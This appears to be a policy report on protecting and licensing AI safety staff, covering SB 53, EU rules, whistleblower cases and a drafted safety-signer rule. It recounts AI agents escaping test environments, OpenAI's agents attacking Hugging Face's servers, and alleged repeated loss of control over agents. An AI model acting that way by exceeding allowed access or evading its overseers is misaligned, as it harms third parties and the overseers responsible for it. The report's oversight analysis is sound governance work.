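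Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, gives more authority to one named employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. This formally gave the officer something close to a veto, but the board could change the policy, and it lacked the protection from removal that German law gives data protection officers. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post that month. As a founder, he is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but he also has a large financial stake in the products he is checking.

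Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. The officer can hold the company only to the rules it keeps in the policy, so the company can limit his power by removing rules.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind refers the question of how to respond to a dangerous capability to internal committees such as its AGI Safety Council. The committee members work for Google, whose management can change the membership or the framework.

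AI companies do sometimes pause their work. By late October 2026, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from members of Congress described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). The members asked OpenAI to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place, because the company could otherwise end it whenever it chose.

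### What California's SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these internal rules legal force. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, sets out the law's main terms.

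A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. So if a framework promised that a particular officer would approve each release, a release without her approval could be unlawful. But the developer writes the framework and can amend it, provided it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The maximum fine for one violation is also less than 0.2 per cent of any such developer's annual revenue.

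SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee, or use a contract or policy to silence her, if she reports either of two things:

1. The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
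2. The developer has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its published framework or making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but doesn't have to be right. She may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on what the company has done. Rule 1.13 doesn't give company lawyers a similar right to an answer.

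The remedies in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code are good by the standards of American employment law. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees, and the burdens of proof are the same as for nuclear workers. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. That would have helped David Welch, whose bank refused to take him back while it appealed.

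SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve one of a few causes, which Kodama and Chen list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, autonomous cyberattacks, autonomous crimes such as murder or theft, and models that evade their developers' or users' control.

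The tester whose model gives useful help with attacks on power grids might therefore have no protection on the first ground. If human hackers would direct the attack, it is probably not autonomous, even if a blackout might kill many people. She would be safer relying on the second ground. If the company's framework promised to add certain safeguards before releasing a model with that ability, and her managers plan to release it without them, she can report the broken promise without proving that 50 people might die.

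Eligibility for protection is narrow too. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who builds the company's servers and notices agents escaping from a test environment may not qualify, because her job may not involve assessing risk. She would then have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any California employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. That section would not protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

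### Protection elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that Illinois has also adopted a similar framework. For employees in both states, the general whistleblower laws matter at least as much. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) identifies New York as an exception. Section 740 of its Labor Law also covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act to cover reports of such dangers from January 2025.

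From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects reports to the employer and to public authorities. It also protects going public in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. Kodama and Chen write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code.

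Beyond reporting, the code requires signatories to keep their risk management staff independent, allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, and give the people who evaluate a model adequate access to it before release. It recommends at least 20 business days. A tester whose manager left her out until the day before launch could point to this written standard, which no American law gives her. But she couldn't enforce it herself. Enforcement is up to the European Commission, which may not know how many days she had.

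| Law | Whom it protects | What she may report | To whom | Does it protect a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address critical safety risks | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, her superiors, or covered colleagues who can investigate | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of law | Government, her superiors, or colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if taking part would break the law |
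| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Her superiors or a public body | Yes, on the same grounds |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors | A breach of the AI Act | Employer or public authorities; the public in limited cases | No |

New York law comes closest to giving a tester a right to refuse. If she reasonably believes that releasing a model would substantially and specifically endanger the public, she may refuse to help and can sue if the company fires her for it. A test result showing that safeguards fail would support her case much better than a general fear of AI. The right is little use to the many safety staff who work in San Francisco. In California, a tester can refuse to write a misleading statement about catastrophic risk for a published report,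 because SB 53 forbids such statements. If her manager asks her only to make a false entry in a private log, she may struggle to find a law that the entry would break.

None of these laws gives her a veto, and none obliges her to refuse or report anything, as an engineer's licensing rules would.

### The proposals in Congress

Sayidali and colleagues compare three federal proposals, none of which had become law as of August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan bill, has its own whistleblower provisions.

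Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anybody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this much better than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, probably rightly. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, an employee might have seen that a test environment was weak without being able to predict a billion dollars of damage, which the federal bill would not require her to do.

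The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration, and the version in the defence bill would cover contractors. But like SB 53, it would not let a tester veto a release.

### Silence agreements and a disputed dismissal

Pressure for such laws grew in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI. He could keep nearly $2 million in vested shares only if he signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

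SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using such agreements to stop covered employees from making protected reports, but companies can still fire people for other reasons. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to object to the next launch can tell which account is right.

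### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

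OpenAI has explained the dismissals consistently but in little detail. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate reason to protect it, because such details could help an attacker.

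The three researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each gave a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
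- Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, he also said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
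- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked its IT staff to remove it, and they had not done so. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about OpenAI's newest models. They asked the company to explain clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups.

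The two accounts are partly compatible. The letter describes policies on the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". This supports the researchers' complaint that they had no clear rule to follow, but one of them may still have broken a rule that did exist. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules it thinks they broke and when it adopted them. It should be able to do this without revealing the information itself.

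Further details came from the letter that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. It found that they had disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The setting can help hide a leak, but many people use it for ordinary privacy, so it is weak evidence by itself. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

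### Whether the law protects talking to METR

SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect an employee who takes her concerns to METR, because METR is not the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superior or a colleague. Section 1102.5 has a similar list of recipients. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that he thought the law probably shouldn't protect them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him and agrees that the three fired employees probably would not qualify as whistleblowers on what was then known.

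Bullock's position is reasonable when an employee picks the outside group herself. A private organisation may have weak security or share what it learns with a competitor, and it has no public duty to act on a warning. His position is less convincing when the company chose the group. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and appointed Korbak to deal with it. An evaluator in that position needs candid answers, and employees will be reluctant to give them if they can be fired for crossing an unclear boundary.

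British law protects some disclosures to private bodies. Under section 43G of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker may take a concern beyond her employer and regulators if she reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably. She must usually have already raised it with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of its researchers may have more freedom to talk to an outside evaluator than OpenAI's staff in San Francisco.

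The three researchers might still have a claim under California law if they could show that OpenAI fired them partly for what they told people inside the company. Warnings to managers and directors can count as protected reports, but the researchers would have to point to one about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. General arguments for better monitoring would probably not be enough. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee whose employer believes that she has told the government something, or may do so. OpenAI would respond with its evidence about how the researchers handled information, and would win if it could prove convincingly that it would have fired them for that alone.

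### What has happened since

In his letter, Casar asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired others for raising safety concerns. He also asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The company does not have to reply to a letter from individual members of Congress.

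The lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If this account, which comes from the *New York Times*, is right, the employees did what SB 53 encourages by reporting the problem inside the company, but the law did not require the executives to stop the tests.

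California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which protect the public rather than employees, so a victory might change how OpenAI tests its models without giving the three researchers their jobs back.

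The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". If that is true, employees may be the state's best source on what went wrong. SB 53 would fully protect a covered employee who gave the Attorney General the same facts she had discussed with METR.

### The White House accord

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which AI companies agreed to in late September 2026, relies on outside evaluators instead of employees. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed it two days before the firings, according to Koch. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

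Koch and his two co-authors, who include a former employee of an AI company and people who help whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. OpenAI denies that this was the reason, so the accusation goes further than the evidence. Their stronger criticism is that the accord is only a moral commitment. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed, but a court can't order the company to let the evaluator in.

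The amount of access evaluators get matters as much as the promise to allow it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days, which critics thought too short. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea", and the three researchers have asked the company to follow through. An evaluator with that access could learn a good deal without relying on any one employee. But it would still need staff to explain what the records mean and which experiments are missing from them, and the accord gives those staff no right they could enforce if the company fired them for answering.

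## Whether AI engineers could be licensed

A structural engineer who refuses to seal a drawing can cite her licensing rules, and her employer knows that any replacement must follow the same rules. AI safety staff have no licensing rules to cite, because AI companies can hire people without a license to build or test their models. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that AI engineering should be a licensed profession, like medicine.

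### Sharma's proposal

Sharma would require a licence for building commercial AI products. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not need one, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. A licensing board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model should count, but leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model should, so AI safety staff might fall outside the profession. The board could also revise its decisions over time, much as nurse practitioners are now allowed to do work that only doctors once did.

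The board would be federal because AI products cross state lines. It would include lay members and equal numbers of practising and non-practising members. Together with professional associations, it would write binding technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting criteria, testing them in clinics and taking public comments. She finds the existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison.

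Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board, which could fine an engineer, order her to retrain, limit the work she may do or revoke her licence. Sharma suggests making whoever gives final approval to a product responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of training data to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). She takes this idea from the response to the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, when the American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer who sealed the design responsible for every part of it.

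People harmed by a product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and no contract could remove that right. The court would judge her by customary care, meaning what other experts say competent members of the profession do. An engineer who followed a minority view would not be liable if responsible experts supported it. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

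### The shield against management

Sharma argues that a licence would let engineers refuse bad orders. A company that told an engineer to break a professional standard would be telling her to commit malpractice, and could be liable too. If the profession prohibited the open release of very capable models, for example, Meta could not make its engineers do so. The engineer could also take her licence to a competitor or start her own company. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, calls the professional standard a "trump card" in disputes over development.

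Sharma is too optimistic in comparing the engineer to a doctor whose hospital can't make her see twice as many patients if their care would suffer. A manager can shorten appointments without ordering anyone to give bad care, and the owners of a Californian fertility practice got their way by replacing the doctor in charge. Nothing in the licensing proposal stops an AI company from firing an engineer who refuses an order.

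A licence would still help her. Her replacement would have to follow the same standards, and she could cite a binding federal rule if she sued under the public-policy exception. The rule would have to be specific, though. A promise to "do no harm" would probably fail, as the Hippocratic oath did in Grace Pierce's case against Ortho.

Sharma also expects the profession to require engineers to share safety information across companies. She points out that the American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain. Such a rule might have helped the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 over their handling of information, but only if it overrode the company's confidentiality rules. The legal profession's own rules, by contrast, put the client's secrets ahead of most dangers to outsiders.

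### When courts should defer to a profession

Sharma believes that courts won't apply customary care to AI engineers until the law licenses them. She relies partly on a 1992 case in which a federal judge refused to treat computer consultants as professionals because no licensing rules or higher code of ethics bound them. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi replies that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for customary care to apply. Courts first applied it to doctors when medical training and ethics were poor. Choi accepts, however, that the most recent *Restatement* of tort law defines professions by features such as education and licensing, so Sharma is probably right about what courts would do now.

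Choi would apply customary care to an occupation that meets three conditions:

1. Its members have to rely on judgement, because the science is uncertain.
2. Serious harm is sometimes unavoidable, even when they do competent work.
3. Society needs the service despite that harm.

Suppose every AI company tests new models for two days before release, and criminals use one company's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the company and the engineer who approved the release.

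| Legal standard | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Was two days of testing reasonable? | The hospital can win if the jury thinks the whole industry is careless |
| Customary care | Did the engineer do what competent engineers do? | The engineer wins |
| Strict liability | Did the model cause the harm? | The hospital wins, however careful the testing was |

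Customary care requires only what the profession usually does, so in this example it protects everyone involved in a hurried release. Choi stresses that it is not a higher standard than ordinary negligence. Sharma would reply that mandatory written standards would improve customary practice, so her case for malpractice liability depends on the profession writing good standards.

Choi thinks that ordinary software developers meet all three conditions and that the people who train AI models are a closer case. Trainers choose many settings by trial and error, but they make fewer decisions than programmers do and can measure a model's errors more easily. Their work certainly causes harm, but in 2024 Choi did not think that society depended on AI as it depends on medicine. He preferred strict liability for the time being, which is how American law treated aviation in its early years. Society relies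 on AI much more now, which weakens that argument. Choi also asked why the law should trust an occupation to govern itself when several of its best-known members say it can't, and that doubt has lasted better.

### Four things medicine had and AI lacked

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, examined the lists of ethical principles that companies, governments and other bodies were publishing for AI. There were at least 84, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argued that they would achieve less than the medical ones because AI development lacked four things:

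- **A shared aim.** Doctors broadly agree that they serve the patient. AI developers have no patient, and their companies put shareholders first.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has revised its standards over centuries, often after scandals. AI developers come from many fields and have no agreed idea of a good developer.
- **Proven ways to turn principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees and detailed policies. Two AI developers who both promise "fairness" may mean incompatible things.
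- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose her licence. A programmer whom a computing society expels can carry on programming.

Mittelstadt cited some evidence that the last gap matters. In one study, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on codes of ethics in general found that they reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

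The third and fourth gaps have narrowed since 2019. Developers now test models for specific dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, and publish frameworks that explain how they will respond to those dangers. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the EU's code of practice tells companies to give evaluators proper access to models. But these rules apply to companies. A tester who signs a misleading report still has no licence that could be revoked, and no law requires her to put the public first.

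Events such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could play the role that scandals played in medicine. So far they have led to a lawsuit and an argument about dismissals, but not to agreement on what a good tester should have done.

Mittelstadt suggested first licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. This is narrower and more practical than licensing everyone who builds commercial AI. He also warned against treating a company's failures as those of individuals, which is a difficulty for any licence.

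### The failure of the software engineering exam

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, and its board asked the ACM and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, for help with an exam. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. According to Communications of the ACM, the ACM's magazine, the ACM's council decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 it withdrew from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing.

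The council objected partly because a software engineer could get a licence only as a professional engineer, which meant passing exams on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, argued that nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe programs, because there were no "building codes for programs". It also said that the Texas scheme covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, who arguably mattered most. Some council members also suspected that licensing bodies wanted the fees. In Canada, engineering bodies had sued a university for offering a software engineering degree outside its engineering school.

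Some members of the ACM's advisory panel hoped that licensing would help the field to mature, and Sharma also thinks it would. The history of medicine gives this view some support. Sharma reports that in the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and that compulsory licences and longer training followed. The council thought the harm of licensing too early outweighed any such benefit.

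Supporters of licensing went ahead without the ACM. The IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA, NSPE and the Texas board developed a national exam with NCEES. Ten boards wrote letters in favour, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Candidates first sat the exam in 2013.

The software engineering PE exam attracted only 81 candidates in its first five annual sittings, about 16 a year. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. Its board voted in February 2018 to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

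Tim Miller, who ran the exams, gave two reasons. Few software graduates were taking the general engineering exam that comes first, and it was hard to attract candidates when state boards did not regulate software engineering. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who sits on an IEEE-USA licensing committee, agrees that many competent software engineers lack the background for the general exam. He recommends the computer engineering exam, which is still available, to those who can pass it.

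Software engineers had little reason to take an exam their jobs did not require, so the exam's failure is poor evidence on whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer. Sharma's plan avoids both of Miller's problems, because a separate federal board could drop thermodynamics from the exam and nobody could build commercial AI without a licence. The plan would still face the ACM's objection that there was no agreed standard to test people on.

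### What a licence for AI safety work could rest on

The older engineering licences depend on an agreed body of knowledge, a standard that a tribunal can apply, and a defined act that only licence holders may perform. AI safety work has part of such a body of knowledge and part of such a standard, but no act reserved for licence holders.

Much of the basic knowledge is settled. Developers should not test a model on the examples they trained it on, and the test data should resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Sharma describes what happened when developers ignored such rules while rushing out hundreds of AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review examined 731 of the tools and found good evidence for five, while another looked at 62 and found none fit for use on patients. Reviewers could spot the mistakes, so a licensing board could test people on how to avoid them.

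Experts agree much less about when a powerful model is safe enough to release. Choi points out that a model can pass its tests and then do badly in real use, or behave strangely under attack. Safety experts also disagree about how long testing should take. The EU's code recommends at least 20 business days for evaluators, while OpenAI gave outside groups six to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has changed its position on whether to stop training whenever its safeguards fall short.

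Sharma's answer is that no profession has complete standards. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and a profession can begin by prohibiting the worst conduct. This is a good answer for some complaints that a tribunal might hear. Suppose a tester signs a report stating that a model will not help anyone attack a power grid:

- If she ran no tests, or left out the ones the model failed, a tribunal could discipline her today, much as an engineering board can punish somebody for sealing plans she never checked.
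- If she tested for six days, the tribunal would need a rule on how long is enough. The EU's recommendation is a start, but it concerns evaluators' access and it is not binding.
- If she tested thoroughly, reported everything and judged the remaining risk acceptable, other experts would probably give evidence on both sides. The tribunal would be deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is a question for a legislature.

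A licence could therefore enforce honest and competent testing fairly soon, but not good judgement about releases.

No American or EU law reserves any part of AI development for qualified people. Sharma's category of building commercial AI would be hard to police because it could cover anyone from a researcher training a frontier model to a shop assistant adapting a chatbot for customers. Her exemption for research, however, could leave out too much. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing models that no customer had yet bought, so a company might argue that the staff running such tests didn't need licences.

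Licensing would work better if it covered a narrower act. The closest equivalent to sealing a drawing would be signing the safety report for a new model above a set size. California already uses computing power as a threshold, and an official could check for the signature. But very few people would ever sign such a report, perhaps too few to support an exam, a board and a tribunal. If there are only a few dozen positions, it may be simpler to protect the post by law, as the EU does for the people who certify medicines, than to create a profession.

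### Whether licensing would strengthen the big companies

Critics of licensing say that established practitioners use it to keep competitors out. Sharma concedes that some licences are hard to defend. Cosmetologists in the United States, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She also accepts that medical boards often lack the money to investigate bad doctors. She would fund the AI board properly, open its disciplinary process to the public and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

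Sharma also cites a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, was subject to antitrust law. That safeguard might not cover a federal AI board, because antitrust law does not generally apply to federal agencies.

Sharma argues that licensing companies or models would strengthen the big companies, but licensing individuals would weaken them because engineers could take their licences to a start-up. This is plausible for small products but not for frontier models. Sharma herself cites estimates that training one system could cost up to $500 million within ten years, and a licence wouldn't provide that money. The big companies also employ most of the experts who would write the standards. In 2011 industry and universities hired roughly equal shares of new AI PhDs, but by 2021 industry hired more than twice as many as universities. Lay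 members on the standards body could outvote the companies' engineers, but would depend on those engineers to explain the technology.

### Who would take the blame

Large teams build AI systems, and Mittelstadt notes that the mistakes can rarely be traced to one person. Sharma's rule would simplify this by making the final approver answer for everything. That is fair to an engineer of record, who controls the design and can refuse to seal it, but it would be unfair to an AI engineer who gets a finished model a week before launch and can't inspect how colleagues chose the data. A company could also find somebody willing to sign and then blame her if the model caused harm.

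Insurance makes malpractice liability less frightening for the engineer, but also a weaker deterrent. If her employer pays the premiums, her own money is mostly safe and the remaining threat is losing her licence. Sharma expects the company's liability to make managers more careful. A matching duty on the company not to hide information from the approving engineer or overrule her would be more reliable. Without that duty, the public might be able to punish the engineer while the company still controlled the decision.

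### Licensing people when AI writes the code

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, so a licence to write AI software would not cover a growing share of the work. Such a licence was already a poor fit for AI models because, as Choi explains, people choose a neural network's structure, data and settings, and training then produces the model without further human intervention. AI agents now help make those choices too, which leaves fewer human decisions for a licence to cover.

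The licence would have to cover supervision and approval instead, like North Carolina's rule for engineers who use AI. A company whose agents can run thousands of tests overnight will want the engineer to read only a summary. A useful standard would therefore specify how many results she must check herself, and forbid her to sign if she can't explain how the agents reached them.

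## Drafting and testing a protected role for AI safety staff

Few people would ever sign a frontier model's safety report, so a legislature could protect the job without creating a profession. SB 53 already comes close to identifying the decision they would sign for. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to explain how it reviews its safety assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of those assessments, but it can wait until it releases the model to do so, and nobody has to sign the summary.

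### A draft rule

The rule below is this report's illustration, and no legislature has considered it. It would add to SB 53 and use that act's definitions. The regulator could be California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives developers' incident reports. A signer is a developer's employee who holds the protected post.

1. A large frontier developer may not release a new frontier model, or use it extensively inside the company, until both of its signers have certified the safety assessment. Each certificate states that the developer ran every test its published framework requires, that the assessment includes every result relevant to catastrophic risk, and that the model and its safeguards met the framework's limits.
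2. If a signer refuses and the developer thinks she is wrong, it may ask the regulator for an independent expert. The expert hears both sides, repeats the disputed test and decides within ten business days. The decision binds both sides.
3. A signer who has certified an assessment may still object that the release would seriously endanger the public. The developer must then wait ten business days, and a majority of its directors must sign their reasons before it goes ahead.
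4. Each developer employs two signers with experience of testing AI models. The developer chooses one and the regulator chooses the other. Neither may manage the development or sale of models, and their pay may not depend on release dates, sales or the share price.
5. Nobody at the developer may tell a signer what to decide, or reward or punish her for a decision. Colleagues may give her evidence and argue with her about it.
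6. The developer may not dismiss, demote or reassign a signer, or cut her pay, without the regulator's consent. The regulator replies within ten business days, and consents only if the developer proves serious misconduct or shows that she can no longer do the job. In an emergency the developer may suspend her access immediately, and the regulator then names a temporary signer.
7. Signers receive the model, the test records and the help of relevant staff at least 20 business days before release. They control their own budget, which the developer may not cut without the regulator's consent.
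8. A signer must report every refusal, every objection and any pressure on her to the directors and the regulator within one business day. She may share safety information with the regulator, and with any outside evaluator that the developer has hired or the regulator has approved.
9. A developer that releases a model without both certificates must pay up to 1 per cent of a year's revenue, measured at the rate of its latest quarter, and a court may order it to withdraw the model. For pressuring or punishing a signer the limit is 0.1 per cent, and each manager responsible must pay up to $250,000.
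10. The regulator may fine or remove a signer who knowingly or recklessly certifies a false assessment, and may remove one whose refusals experts repeatedly overturn. She is not liable for harm that honest testing missed. She keeps any other legal remedies she has.

### Veto, delay or advice

A legislature could give the signer a veto, a power to delay the release until the directors give written reasons, or only a right to advise. That choice affects what the other clauses must cover.

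| Clause | Veto | Delay with written reasons | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate | No release without it | Release ten business days after a refusal, once the directors sign their reasons | Release at any time |
| 2. Independent expert | Needed, or one mistake could block a model for good | Optional, because the delay ends anyway | Not needed |
| 3. Objection to the remaining risk | She decides how much risk the public bears | The directors decide and sign for it | The directors can ignore it |
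| 4. Holder | The regulator should choose at least one signer | The regulator should approve the developer's choice | The developer can choose |
| 5. Ban on instructions | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 6. Removal | Useful, though firing her doesn't supply the missing certificate | Needed, or the developer could fire her to end the delay | Needed, because the developer loses nothing by firing her |
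| 7. Access and budget | The developer has a reason to help, as it wants her signature | The delay should start only when she has full access | The law must set minimums |
| 8. Reporting | Mainly reveals pressure | Gives the regulator time to act | The only way her advice reaches someone who can stop the release |
| 9. Penalties | For releasing without a certificate | For releasing early or without reasons | For hiding or altering her advice |
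| 10. Her liability | For a false certificate | For a false objection or assessment | For dishonest advice |

The draft gives signers a veto only over matters that another expert could check, such as whether the company ran a test and met its own limit. Qualified persons in the medicines industry have held a veto on similar terms for half a century. A signer who objects to the remaining risk can impose a delay but not a veto, because two competent signers could easily disagree about whether that risk is worth taking. The draft leaves that decision to the directors and requires them to sign it.

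The main weakness of the draft is that the company writes the framework, so a developer that wanted easy certificates could promise fewer tests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a good solution in which a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, and no review could leave the public with a smaller safety margin than the one before. In California, SB 813, a bill analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have a state commission write standards for AI auditors to apply. Without minimum standards of this kind, the signers could do little more than hold a company to its own promises.

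The draft also wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models, because nobody can certify test results before running the tests. A second certificate could cover the test environment, confirming, for example, that agents can't reach the internet from it. Companies set up such environments often, so signers would get regular practice at refusing, which the Challenger engineers never had.

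### What a week's delay is worth

The draft's fines are far larger than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. They need to be that large because, as in the Boeing calculation, a fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from the violation.

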